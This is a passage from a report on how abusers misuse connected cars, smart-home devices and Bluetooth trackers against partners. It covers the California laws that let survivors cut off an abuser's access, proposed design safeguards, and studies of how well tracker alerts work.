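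Children can also complicate these cases. A Scottish court convicted a man under the 2018 Act for loitering near his child's school while his former partner was there to collect the child. He argued that he had come to see his daughter and that his behaviour wasn't directed at her mother. The Sheriff Appeal Court quashed the conviction, according to Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff Appeal Court quashes conviction of man charged under domestic abuse legislation*. A father who watches his former partner's front door through a doorbell camera might also argue that he wanted to see his child and that his behaviour wasn't directed at the mother.

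A couple don't have to live together for the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour to apply. In *R v Steven Southgate* (2026), the man stayed with his partner only at weekends. He demanded to know where she was and who she was with, asked for pictures, and threatened to kill her. The Court of Appeal upheld a total sentence of five years and five months for that offence and a separate threat to kill. Her doorbell had recorded part of an argument. She had also hidden a tracker in his van to get some warning of when he was coming. The judges recounted this without criticism, but a law against all hidden trackers would have made it an offence.

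### Cars with more than one user

There is little direct evidence of abusers tracking partners through carmakers' own apps. Only one of the 39 instances in the 2023 interviews involved a car's app, and the web study included the case of the husband who bought his wife a Tesla. Police cases often involve separate trackers, which carmakers can't switch off. Lancashire Police's *Accrington man jailed for controlling and coercive behaviour* (2026), for example, describes a man who installed a tracker in a woman's car and linked it to his phone.

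The apps can do more than show a location, however. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024) lists starting the ignition, locking the doors, stopping an electric car from charging, sounding the horn and recording video. Lawmakers said such abuse was increasing but gave no count. They also noted that a survivor may share the car's title with the abuser, in which case she can't simply tell the carmaker that the car is hers.

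Under SB 1394, the right to end someone else's remote access to a car depends on who legally possesses the car. Since July 2025, carmakers have had to offer a web page for requesting the disconnection. The person making the request supplies the vehicle's identification number and proof of possession, such as a title or a court order. A court order awarding her the car takes precedence over a joint title. She doesn't have to prove abuse or get the account holder's approval, and the carmaker must act within two business days.

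An earlier draft of the California Legislature's bill set a shorter deadline of one business day for carmakers and let drivers send proof of possession up to 30 days later, but it also required documents supporting the claim of abuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3139* (2024) describes a parallel bill with a similar one-day deadline. In *SB 1394* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that two business days was too long for someone who needed the car to escape. With that deadline, if a woman leaves on a Friday evening, her partner could still track the car until Tuesday.

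The law called for a control inside the car that would let the driver turn off location access without an app or a password. The account holder would not be notified, and only somebody inside the car could turn access back on. Carmakers were supposed to add the control to many existing cars by July 2026 and to new ones from January 2028.

Carmakers told California lawmakers they couldn't meet the deadlines. *SB 719* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records the industry's argument that the disconnection web pages already work, but that carmakers begin developing a car nearly a decade before it reaches the road and a rushed update could damage safety features. The committee listed carmakers and dealers as supporters of a delay and no opponents. The final votes were 67–0 and 33–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB719* (2026), and the governor signed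 the bill on 30 June, the day before the first deadline.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026) gives carmakers until July 2027 to add the control to cars from the 2027 model year or earlier. For 2028 to 2030 models, they must add it as soon as practicable after sale. Neither duty applies if adding it is technologically infeasible. From the 2031 model year, every new car must have the control.

SB 719 also weakened the warning to drivers. Under the 2024 law, a car would have shown when someone outside the car had used its connected services. Now it only has to show that location access is on, so the driver learns that someone could be tracking her but not whether anyone has. The new law covers only vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 6,000 pounds or less. The committee described this as an exemption for commercial vehicles, but many family pickups and large SUVs are heavier. Because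 the limit is in the definition of "vehicle" for the whole chapter, drivers of these heavier vehicles seem to have lost the right to a two-day disconnection as well.

### Phone lines and home devices

These laws are modeled on the federal Safe Connections Act of 2022. It requires phone companies to separate a survivor's line from a plan she shares with her abuser, which would have helped the survivors in the clinic studies who couldn't leave a family plan. Phone companies have had to follow the detailed rules since July 2024. The Act doesn't cover cameras or thermostats that the abuser controls.

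The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) extends the idea to most other connected devices, and Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices* gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The bill covers viewing a device's data as well as controlling the device, so it avoids the doubt about New York's wording.

| | Safe Connections Act | SB 1394, as amended | SB 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
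| What it covers | Lines on a shared mobile plan | Carmakers' phone apps | Connected devices and their accounts |
| Who can ask | A survivor | Anyone with legal possession | A survivor or her representative |
| Proof of abuse | Police or court record, or a professional's signed statement | None | Much the same as for phone lines |
| Other proof | A statement that she uses the line | Vehicle number and title or court order | A document showing exclusive possession or control |
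| What the company must do | Separate the line | End the other person's access | End his access, or explain how to reset the device without a password |
| Deadline | Two business days | Two business days | Two business days |
| Position in October 2026 | In force | Requests in force, in-car features delayed | In force |

If the Ring owner lived in California today, Amazon could no longer insist on the partner's password, because SB 50 forbids companies to require another user's approval or add their own conditions. The owner would still need to prove both the abuse and exclusive possession of the device. A restraining order that also awarded the devices might prove both, but one that only kept the partner away from the house might not be enough if the company decided that it didn't establish who possessed the doorbell.

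Survivors who still live with the abuser will usually not meet the second requirement. The law is designed for the situation described in the California State Senate fact sheet on the bill, in which an abuser can still access devices after leaving home.

SB 50 doesn't cover devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports. It also excludes accessories that connect only through another device and that nobody can access separately. Some smart bulbs connect through a hub this way, so a survivor might have to make her request about the hub instead.

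Companies can choose to explain how to reset a device instead of removing the abuser's access themselves. A reset is quick and works for someone alone in the house with the device. But it may erase settings or history the victim wanted as evidence, and SB 50 doesn't require the company to save a copy first. If a reset needs only physical access, an abuser who visits to collect the children can do it too.

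Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 bans shared default passwords and makes manufacturers say how long they will provide security updates. Australia's rules for smart devices, in force since March 2026, are similar. Neither gives survivors a procedure for removing a partner who has a valid login. The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise cyberstalking, including some repeated monitoring of a person's movements, by June 2027. It is aimed at offenders rather than the companies that run their accounts.

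### Ownership, false claims and notice

A person can lose access to a device and still own it. SB 1394 explicitly provides that disconnecting someone's app from a car does not affect legal ownership of the car. A similar rule for homes would let the person living there control the devices now and leave a divorce court to decide later who owns them. Stephenson and colleagues go further and propose that the law treat a home's devices and accounts as part of the home, so that an order to leave the home would also end access to them.

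Relying on possession can help the abuser. If an abusive husband's name is the only one on the title, he can use SB 1394 to remove his wife from the app without alleging anything about her. She would need a court order to remove him. With a joint title and no order, either spouse could apparently apply to remove the other, and the statute has no rule for choosing between them.

SB 50 makes false claims harder by requiring evidence from someone other than the survivor, but an abuser may be able to get such evidence. A police report that only records his complaint is enough. California judges can also issue a temporary restraining order based on one person's testimony, before hearing from the other. The abuser would still have to show that he has exclusive possession of the device, which should stop most attempts to use the law against a woman living in the home. Anyone who lies in a signed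 affidavit risks prosecution for perjury.

The harm a mistake causes depends on the device. If a company wrongly removes someone from a doorbell camera, they lose a view of the street until they regain access, but someone wrongly removed from a smart lock may be unable to get into their home. Refusing a genuine removal request can leave an abuser able to unlock the door, so asking for more proof doesn't always make the decision safer.

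The three laws also differ on notice. A phone company must tell the survivor when it plans to formally notify the main account holder, so that she can prepare. SB 50 forbids the company to notify the removed person. This prevents an automatic email from revealing what the survivor has done, but someone removed by mistake gets no explanation, and the statute sets out no way for him to contest the decision with the company.

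He will often notice the loss of access anyway. A survivor may therefore want to choose the day his access ends, but SB 50 gives the company up to two business days to act and doesn't require it to tell her exactly when it will do so.

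## Design changes and what is known of their effects

Under California's SB 50, a survivor still has to ask the company to remove a former partner. Researchers and engineers have proposed product changes that would let her see who is using a device, overrule him or end his access on her own. Most of these proposals are based on reasoning about what an abuser could do. The main exception is alerts about hidden trackers, which researchers have tried on volunteers.

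*Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (Brown, Harkin and Tanczer, 2024) reports an examination of 13 popular devices in early 2020, including home hubs, cameras, doorbells, fitness trackers and an air-conditioning controller. Two of the researchers set up each device following the maker's instructions. They used several accounts, two phones and two laptops to see what a survivor and an abuser could each do, and didn't try to break the security. They found seven design faults and suggested a remedy for each, but didn't build or test the remedies. The sample included products from Google, Amazon and Ring, but no smart lock. The researchers mostly don't say which product had which fault, so the results can't be used to compare makers.

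### Signs that someone is watching

A camera could show a light or make a sound whenever somebody opens its live video. This would make covert viewing harder and alert residents who have no account. One doorbell in the 2020 test let a user watch live with its lights off. Brown and colleagues suggest a steady light while a camera is on and a separate signal, such as a sound, when somebody opens the live video. They also want manufacturers to count live viewing as data collection, even if nobody saves the footage. Otherwise a manufacturer could promise a light whenever the camera collects data and still leave it off during live viewing.

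An abuser could cover the camera's light, watch while his partner is asleep, or choose a camera with no signal. He could also frighten her by opening the video feed many times a day to set off the chime in the hall. There seems to be no published study of whether such signals help survivors notice surveillance. Doorbell research reported from University College London in May 2026 suggests that some products still lack a clear signal.

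### Logs that name people

One hub in the 2020 test blinked green while somebody watched through its camera but kept no record of the viewing, so someone who was out of the room could not learn of it from the hub. A fuller log would record who did what, when, and from which phone or computer, and no single user could delete an entry. It could help a survivor who doubts her memory or needs evidence for a court.

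*Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), a guide by staff at the technology company IBM, gives the invented example of Rob, who turns the heating up to 22 degrees. His partner Angus keeps turning it down to 17 from his phone, until Rob wonders whether he turned it up at all. A thermostat that showed who last changed the temperature would let Rob see that Angus had turned it down.

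However, a log can't show who was using an account. If Angus used Rob's login, the log would show Rob turning down his own heating. Also recording which phone was used would help, but most of the products in the 2020 test didn't do this, and Angus could still use Rob's phone. A log that nobody can delete would also preserve false entries, which an abuser could use as evidence in a custody dispute.

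Logs can also expose the survivor. Under the IBM checklist, makers should notify all users of changes or actions on a shared device, and Burne James and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict their advice on privacy. In another of their examples, Alex secretly buys clothes through a shopping account he shares with his abusive partner, Lana. The app notifies her, and she restricts his access to money for a week.

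One proposed change is to make clear to users what others will see and let them choose. This would help Alex if he had forgotten that the notifications were on. It would help less if Lana insisted on them, because he would have to explain why he had turned them off.

A narrower log might reduce the conflict. It could show people at home every remote command and live viewing, but leave out who comes and goes. If a husband opened the hall camera from his office and his wife later went out, she would learn that he had watched, and he wouldn't learn from the log that she had left. But the same rule would work against her if she fled and he stayed, because he would see her name if she opened the camera from a refuge to check whether it was safe to collect her clothes. No fixed rule about whose actions to show protects the survivor in both situations.

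### Joint administration

Joint administration is meant to stop a sole owner from downgrading or removing everyone else. In the earlier example of a house with two settings, it worked well when whoever was at home took priority.

It is difficult to decide when one administrator of a shared account should be able to remove the other. If either can remove the other, whoever acts first keeps control, and that may well be the partner who knows the settings better. If both have to agree, a survivor can't remove a partner who refuses to go. A third option is to give control of the devices to everyone who lives in the home and withdraw it from anyone who moves out.

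A device would have trouble telling who lives in a home. It might look for phones on the home Wi-Fi, but it would then count a father as a resident when he came to collect his children, or if he had left an old phone in a drawer. A rule that gave control to residents would also give an abuser full control if the survivor moved out. That may be acceptable for the heating, but she could lose camera recordings she needed as evidence.

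Researchers have studied how ordinary households share devices, but no one seems to have tested joint administration among couples with a history of abuse. Making it an optional setting would probably do little, because the users in Zeng and Roesner's study were reluctant to use such controls, and an abuser who sets up the devices has no reason to turn it on.

### Controls that override the app

The IBM checklist also recommends a manual override on anything people can operate remotely. People can use a dial or switch without an account, a password or proof of abuse. A dial would help Rob only if the thermostat ignored remote commands for some time after he turned it, perhaps several hours. Otherwise Angus could send another command.

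An abuser can defeat a physical control by covering it, removing it or punishing anyone who touches it. He can also use it himself when he is in the house. For example, if a survivor has given her sister a front-door code for emergencies, her partner can keep the sister out with an inside bolt that overrides the code. A bolt that the code could always open would let in the sister, but also a former partner who knew the code. If the survivor closes a shutter over a camera lens, the person watching sees the picture go dark.

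For heating and lights, an override seems to have fewer drawbacks than a log because it reveals little and works immediately, but no published test seems to show how often survivors could use an override safely.

### Access that runs out

A former partner often keeps access because nobody remembers that it exists. A product could cancel access that nobody has used for, say, 90 days. This would remove access from an old tablet or a forgotten guest account, but it wouldn't stop someone who checks the camera every night. It could also lock out a survivor who had spent three months in a refuge.

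Asking the household to renew each person's access periodically would be a stronger safeguard. The man who kept access to a family's cameras in the United Arab Emirates might have lost it at the first renewal, because the family would have seen his name. But if only the owner can renew access, an abusive owner can let his wife's access expire and blame the system.

Brown and colleagues recommend repeated reminders or approvals for links between products too. In their test, a home hub could show a doorbell's live picture and receive its motion alerts, but neither product displayed a reminder of the link. They also suggest that apps show who has access each time somebody opens them, and list the phones and computers that connect to the account, as Gmail and Dropbox already do. Some devices had web pages where users could view data or change settings, but none of these showed users a log or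 alerted the account holder when somebody signed in.

Frequent reminders become less effective as people get used to them. If they go to the email address of the man who set everything up in the household, he may also learn from them which accounts to renew.

### Separating without a password

In another of IBM's examples, Jessica asks her partner Sue to set up a smart speaker. When the relationship becomes abusive, Jessica gets a restraining order, but Sue is still signed in and plays threatening messages through the speaker. Jessica doesn't know how to remove her, so she has to put up with the messages or stop using it.

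A separation process would let the person in the home remove the former partner without a password. It should first show her every account, signed-in device and linked service, and let her save a copy of the log. She would then choose when the changes took effect, and the company would make them all at once so that he couldn't get back in through a forgotten tablet. As with SB 50, an abuser could try to use the process against her, and any safeguard that slowed him down could also delay her own request.

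The closest existing tool is Apple's Safety Check, which runs on the iPhone. According to Apple, its Emergency Reset option stops sharing with all people and apps, then takes the user through her emergency contacts, connected devices, the phone numbers that verify her identity, and her password. It saves her progress. The other option, Manage Sharing & Access, lets her review people and apps individually. According to fone.tips, a third-party advice site, Safety Check requires iOS 16 or later and two-factor authentication, so it won't work on much older phones.

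Safety Check would have helped Carol, the composite client whose children's iPad received her notes, by listing the iPad among her connected devices, though she would still have had to realise why it mattered. Safety Check can't take over a doorbell or thermostat account that belongs to her former husband. Apple's *Personal safety overview* covers HomePod speakers as well as phones and computers, and its *Personal Safety User Guide* explains how to stop sharing an AirTag. However, a home with devices from five makers may still need five separate procedures.

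An abuser who can unlock a survivor's iPhone could run Apple's Safety Check himself. He would see whom she shares her location with, and could stop sharing it with a friend who checks that she gets home safely. There seems to be no published trial of whether survivors who use Safety Check keep abusers from accessing their information.

### When to cut him off

Removing a partner's access quickly can provoke them, even though it is the safest response to a burglar. fone.tips reports that Apple's guide advises people to consider the consequences before they stop sharing, because the other person may notice. For the same reason, the IBM guide recommends that technology help a survivor manage her risk while she is still in the relationship, and it treats automatic reports to the police as another way of taking control from her.

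Before a user confirms a change, a product could at least show her what the other person will notice, such as an email or a missing location. It could also let her schedule the change for a day when she is somewhere safe.

Some products could go further and disguise the change, for instance by showing the abuser an ordinary connection error. This might give the woman time to leave. But once abusers learned about the feature, they could suspect it whenever a real fault occurred, and a woman whose broadband failed might be punished for something she hadn't done.

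### What tests of tracker alerts found

Trackers are small tags for finding keys and luggage. They have no satellite receiver, so they rely on nearby phones to report where they are. A phone can also detect an unfamiliar tracker that keeps moving with it and warn the person carrying the phone. OODA Loop's *Unwanted Tracking Alerts Rolling Out to iOS, Android* reports that Apple added cross-platform alerts in iOS 17.5, and that Google supports them on Android 6.0 and later. These alerts let an iPhone warn its owner about a tracker linked to an Android phone, and vice versa.

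In one test, tracking alerts worked much better on iPhones than on Android phones. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) describes the test, in which 50 people knowingly carried an AirTag. All 25 iPhones gave a warning, but only 14 of the 25 Android phones did. With so few phones, the true rate for Android could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 75 per cent, and the iPhone rate could be as low as 86 per cent. Conditions were favourable because all the phones supported the alerts and had the right settings. A partner who can unlock a survivor's phone can change those settings.

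Most tracker alerts arrived after the person being tracked got home. Apple and Google designed them this way to avoid false alarms on buses and in shops, but Gerhardt (2024), in *Will Our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, points out that a stalker may know the address by the time the alert arrives. For a woman who has just moved to a refuge, that could be too late. A husband already knows his wife's address, but the delay may let him find out that she visited a solicitor before she is warned about the tracker.

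For *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues gave 19 people a disguised AirTag and told them that the study was about activity tracking. Most received an alert within a day, but many disregarded it entirely. The message said that an AirTag was moving with them and that its owner could look up its location, but it didn't mention stalking. One participant thought of switching off their phone, which wouldn't have stopped the tracker. Participants who knew more about the technology or this kind of abuse reacted more effectively. The researchers recommend clearer, more urgent wording and step-by-step help with finding the tracker and turning it off.

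An earlier field test, *Stop Following Me!* (2024), took place during a Cambridge student society's game in which players hunt one another. Ninety-one players agreed to be tracked, and 40 of them received trackers. Only one of the 19 who answered a survey afterwards had tried any of the makers' anti-stalking tools. Nine had searched their belongings by hand and ten hadn't looked at all, although they knew somebody might be tracking them.

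These results are weak evidence about the alerts, because players planted only four trackers and the game took place in 2022, before cross-platform alerts were introduced. They are better evidence that people will not use a tool they have to find and start themselves. The tracker's sound may not help much either. In a separate measurement, an AirTag inside a bag reached only 40 decibels at ten centimetres, in a room with background noise of 34 decibels.

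False alarms from tracker alerts are a particular problem for couples. A writer for Android Authority who uses both an iPhone and an Android phone kept getting warnings about the AirTag on his own keys. A woman who often travels with her husband's keys may learn to dismiss the alerts, and if he hid a second tracker, he could blame its alerts on the keys.

The alerts also cover only Bluetooth trackers, not GPS trackers that have their own mobile connection and don't depend on other people's phones. eSafety describes GPS trackers on sale through TikTok Shop in August 2025. The advertisements encouraged people to track a partner secretly and pointed out that the trackers lacked safety features. The shop listed more than 100,000 sales.

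### Testing for abuse before release

Usability testing asks how easily people can use a product. "Abusability" testing asks how easily someone could use it to harm another person. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, adapts four questions that engineers already use in threat modelling:

1. What are you building, and which of its features could someone turn to abuse?
2. What can go wrong when those features meet the usual ways partners get access?
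3. How could the design reduce the harm?
4. Did the analysis work, judging by what happens once people use the product?

A team designing a video doorbell would list live viewing as a feature, then consider how a husband who has the password could use it to spy on his wife. The team might add a chime that sounds during viewing, realise that he could use the chime to frighten her, and try a viewing log instead. After release, it would check whether people still reported secret viewing. Published evidence is scarcest for this last step.

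The IBM guide asks the whole team to read about coercive control and discuss a checklist together. It also asks them to consider the severity of harm when choosing which problems to fix, because a team that considers only cost and likelihood may ignore a rare problem. Someone being locked in a house may then get as much attention as a common nuisance. *Five Technology Design Principles to Combat Domestic Abuse* (Nuttall, 2020) presents IBM's design principles for use across the industry. The guide's own five themes are diversity, privacy and choice, security and data, gaslighting, and technical ability. The guide states that its writers are technologists, not specialists in domestic abuse, and its examples are fictional.

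eSafety recommends combining abusability testing with design work that involves people who have experienced abuse, and consulting companies of all sizes so that the changes are achievable. ETSI, a European standards body, published 35 pages of recommendations for manufacturers in *Implementing Design practices to mitigate consumer IoT-enabled coercive control* (2024), but the report is informative, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

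These methods can find faults, as the 2020 test did. No study seems to have compared products from teams that used them with products from teams that didn't, or to have shown that the methods reduced harm to survivors. One reason to try them anyway is that the usual alternative leaves survivors to protect themselves. Slupska warns that self-defence guides, though important, can create "safety work" for people who already have too much to do.

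### Why makers prefer a single owner

One good reason to tie a device to a single account is to deter theft. If anyone holding a camera could reset it and take over, a thief could sell it more easily. The conflict between preventing theft and preventing abuse is sharpest with trackers, because the software can't distinguish a thief carrying a stolen bag from a woman whose partner has hidden a tracker in hers. *Stop Following Me!* argues that makers have to choose between preventing theft and preventing stalking. Apple says the AirTag is for lost items, not stolen ones. Tile has offered an anti-theft mode that turns off its anti-stalking features for customers who send photographs of their identity documents and agree, under threat of a lawsuit, not to stalk anyone.

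Parents need to be able to stop a six-year-old from unlocking the front door, so makers can't give every member of a household equal rights. But if the owner can register anyone as a child without proof, he can put his wife under the same restrictions. Checking everyone's age would prevent this, but it would require collecting identity documents from the whole family.

Support costs are a more serious objection to giving a device two owners. A support worker can simply follow the owner's instructions when there is only one, but with two may have to settle a dispute between former partners by phone, and a mistake could give an abuser control of the front-door lock. Brown and colleagues accept that design changes will add to development costs, but argue that some need only minor coding and could be included in ordinary software updates. They also note that women are a large group of customers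 and may avoid devices they don't trust.

A product could give two adults equal rights while stopping thieves and children from taking control, but it would need a fair way to handle a separation. Large companies have already responded to pressure over trackers. Small makers are harder to pressure and may be less willing to pay for changes, and an abuser who chooses the household's devices can buy from these makers.
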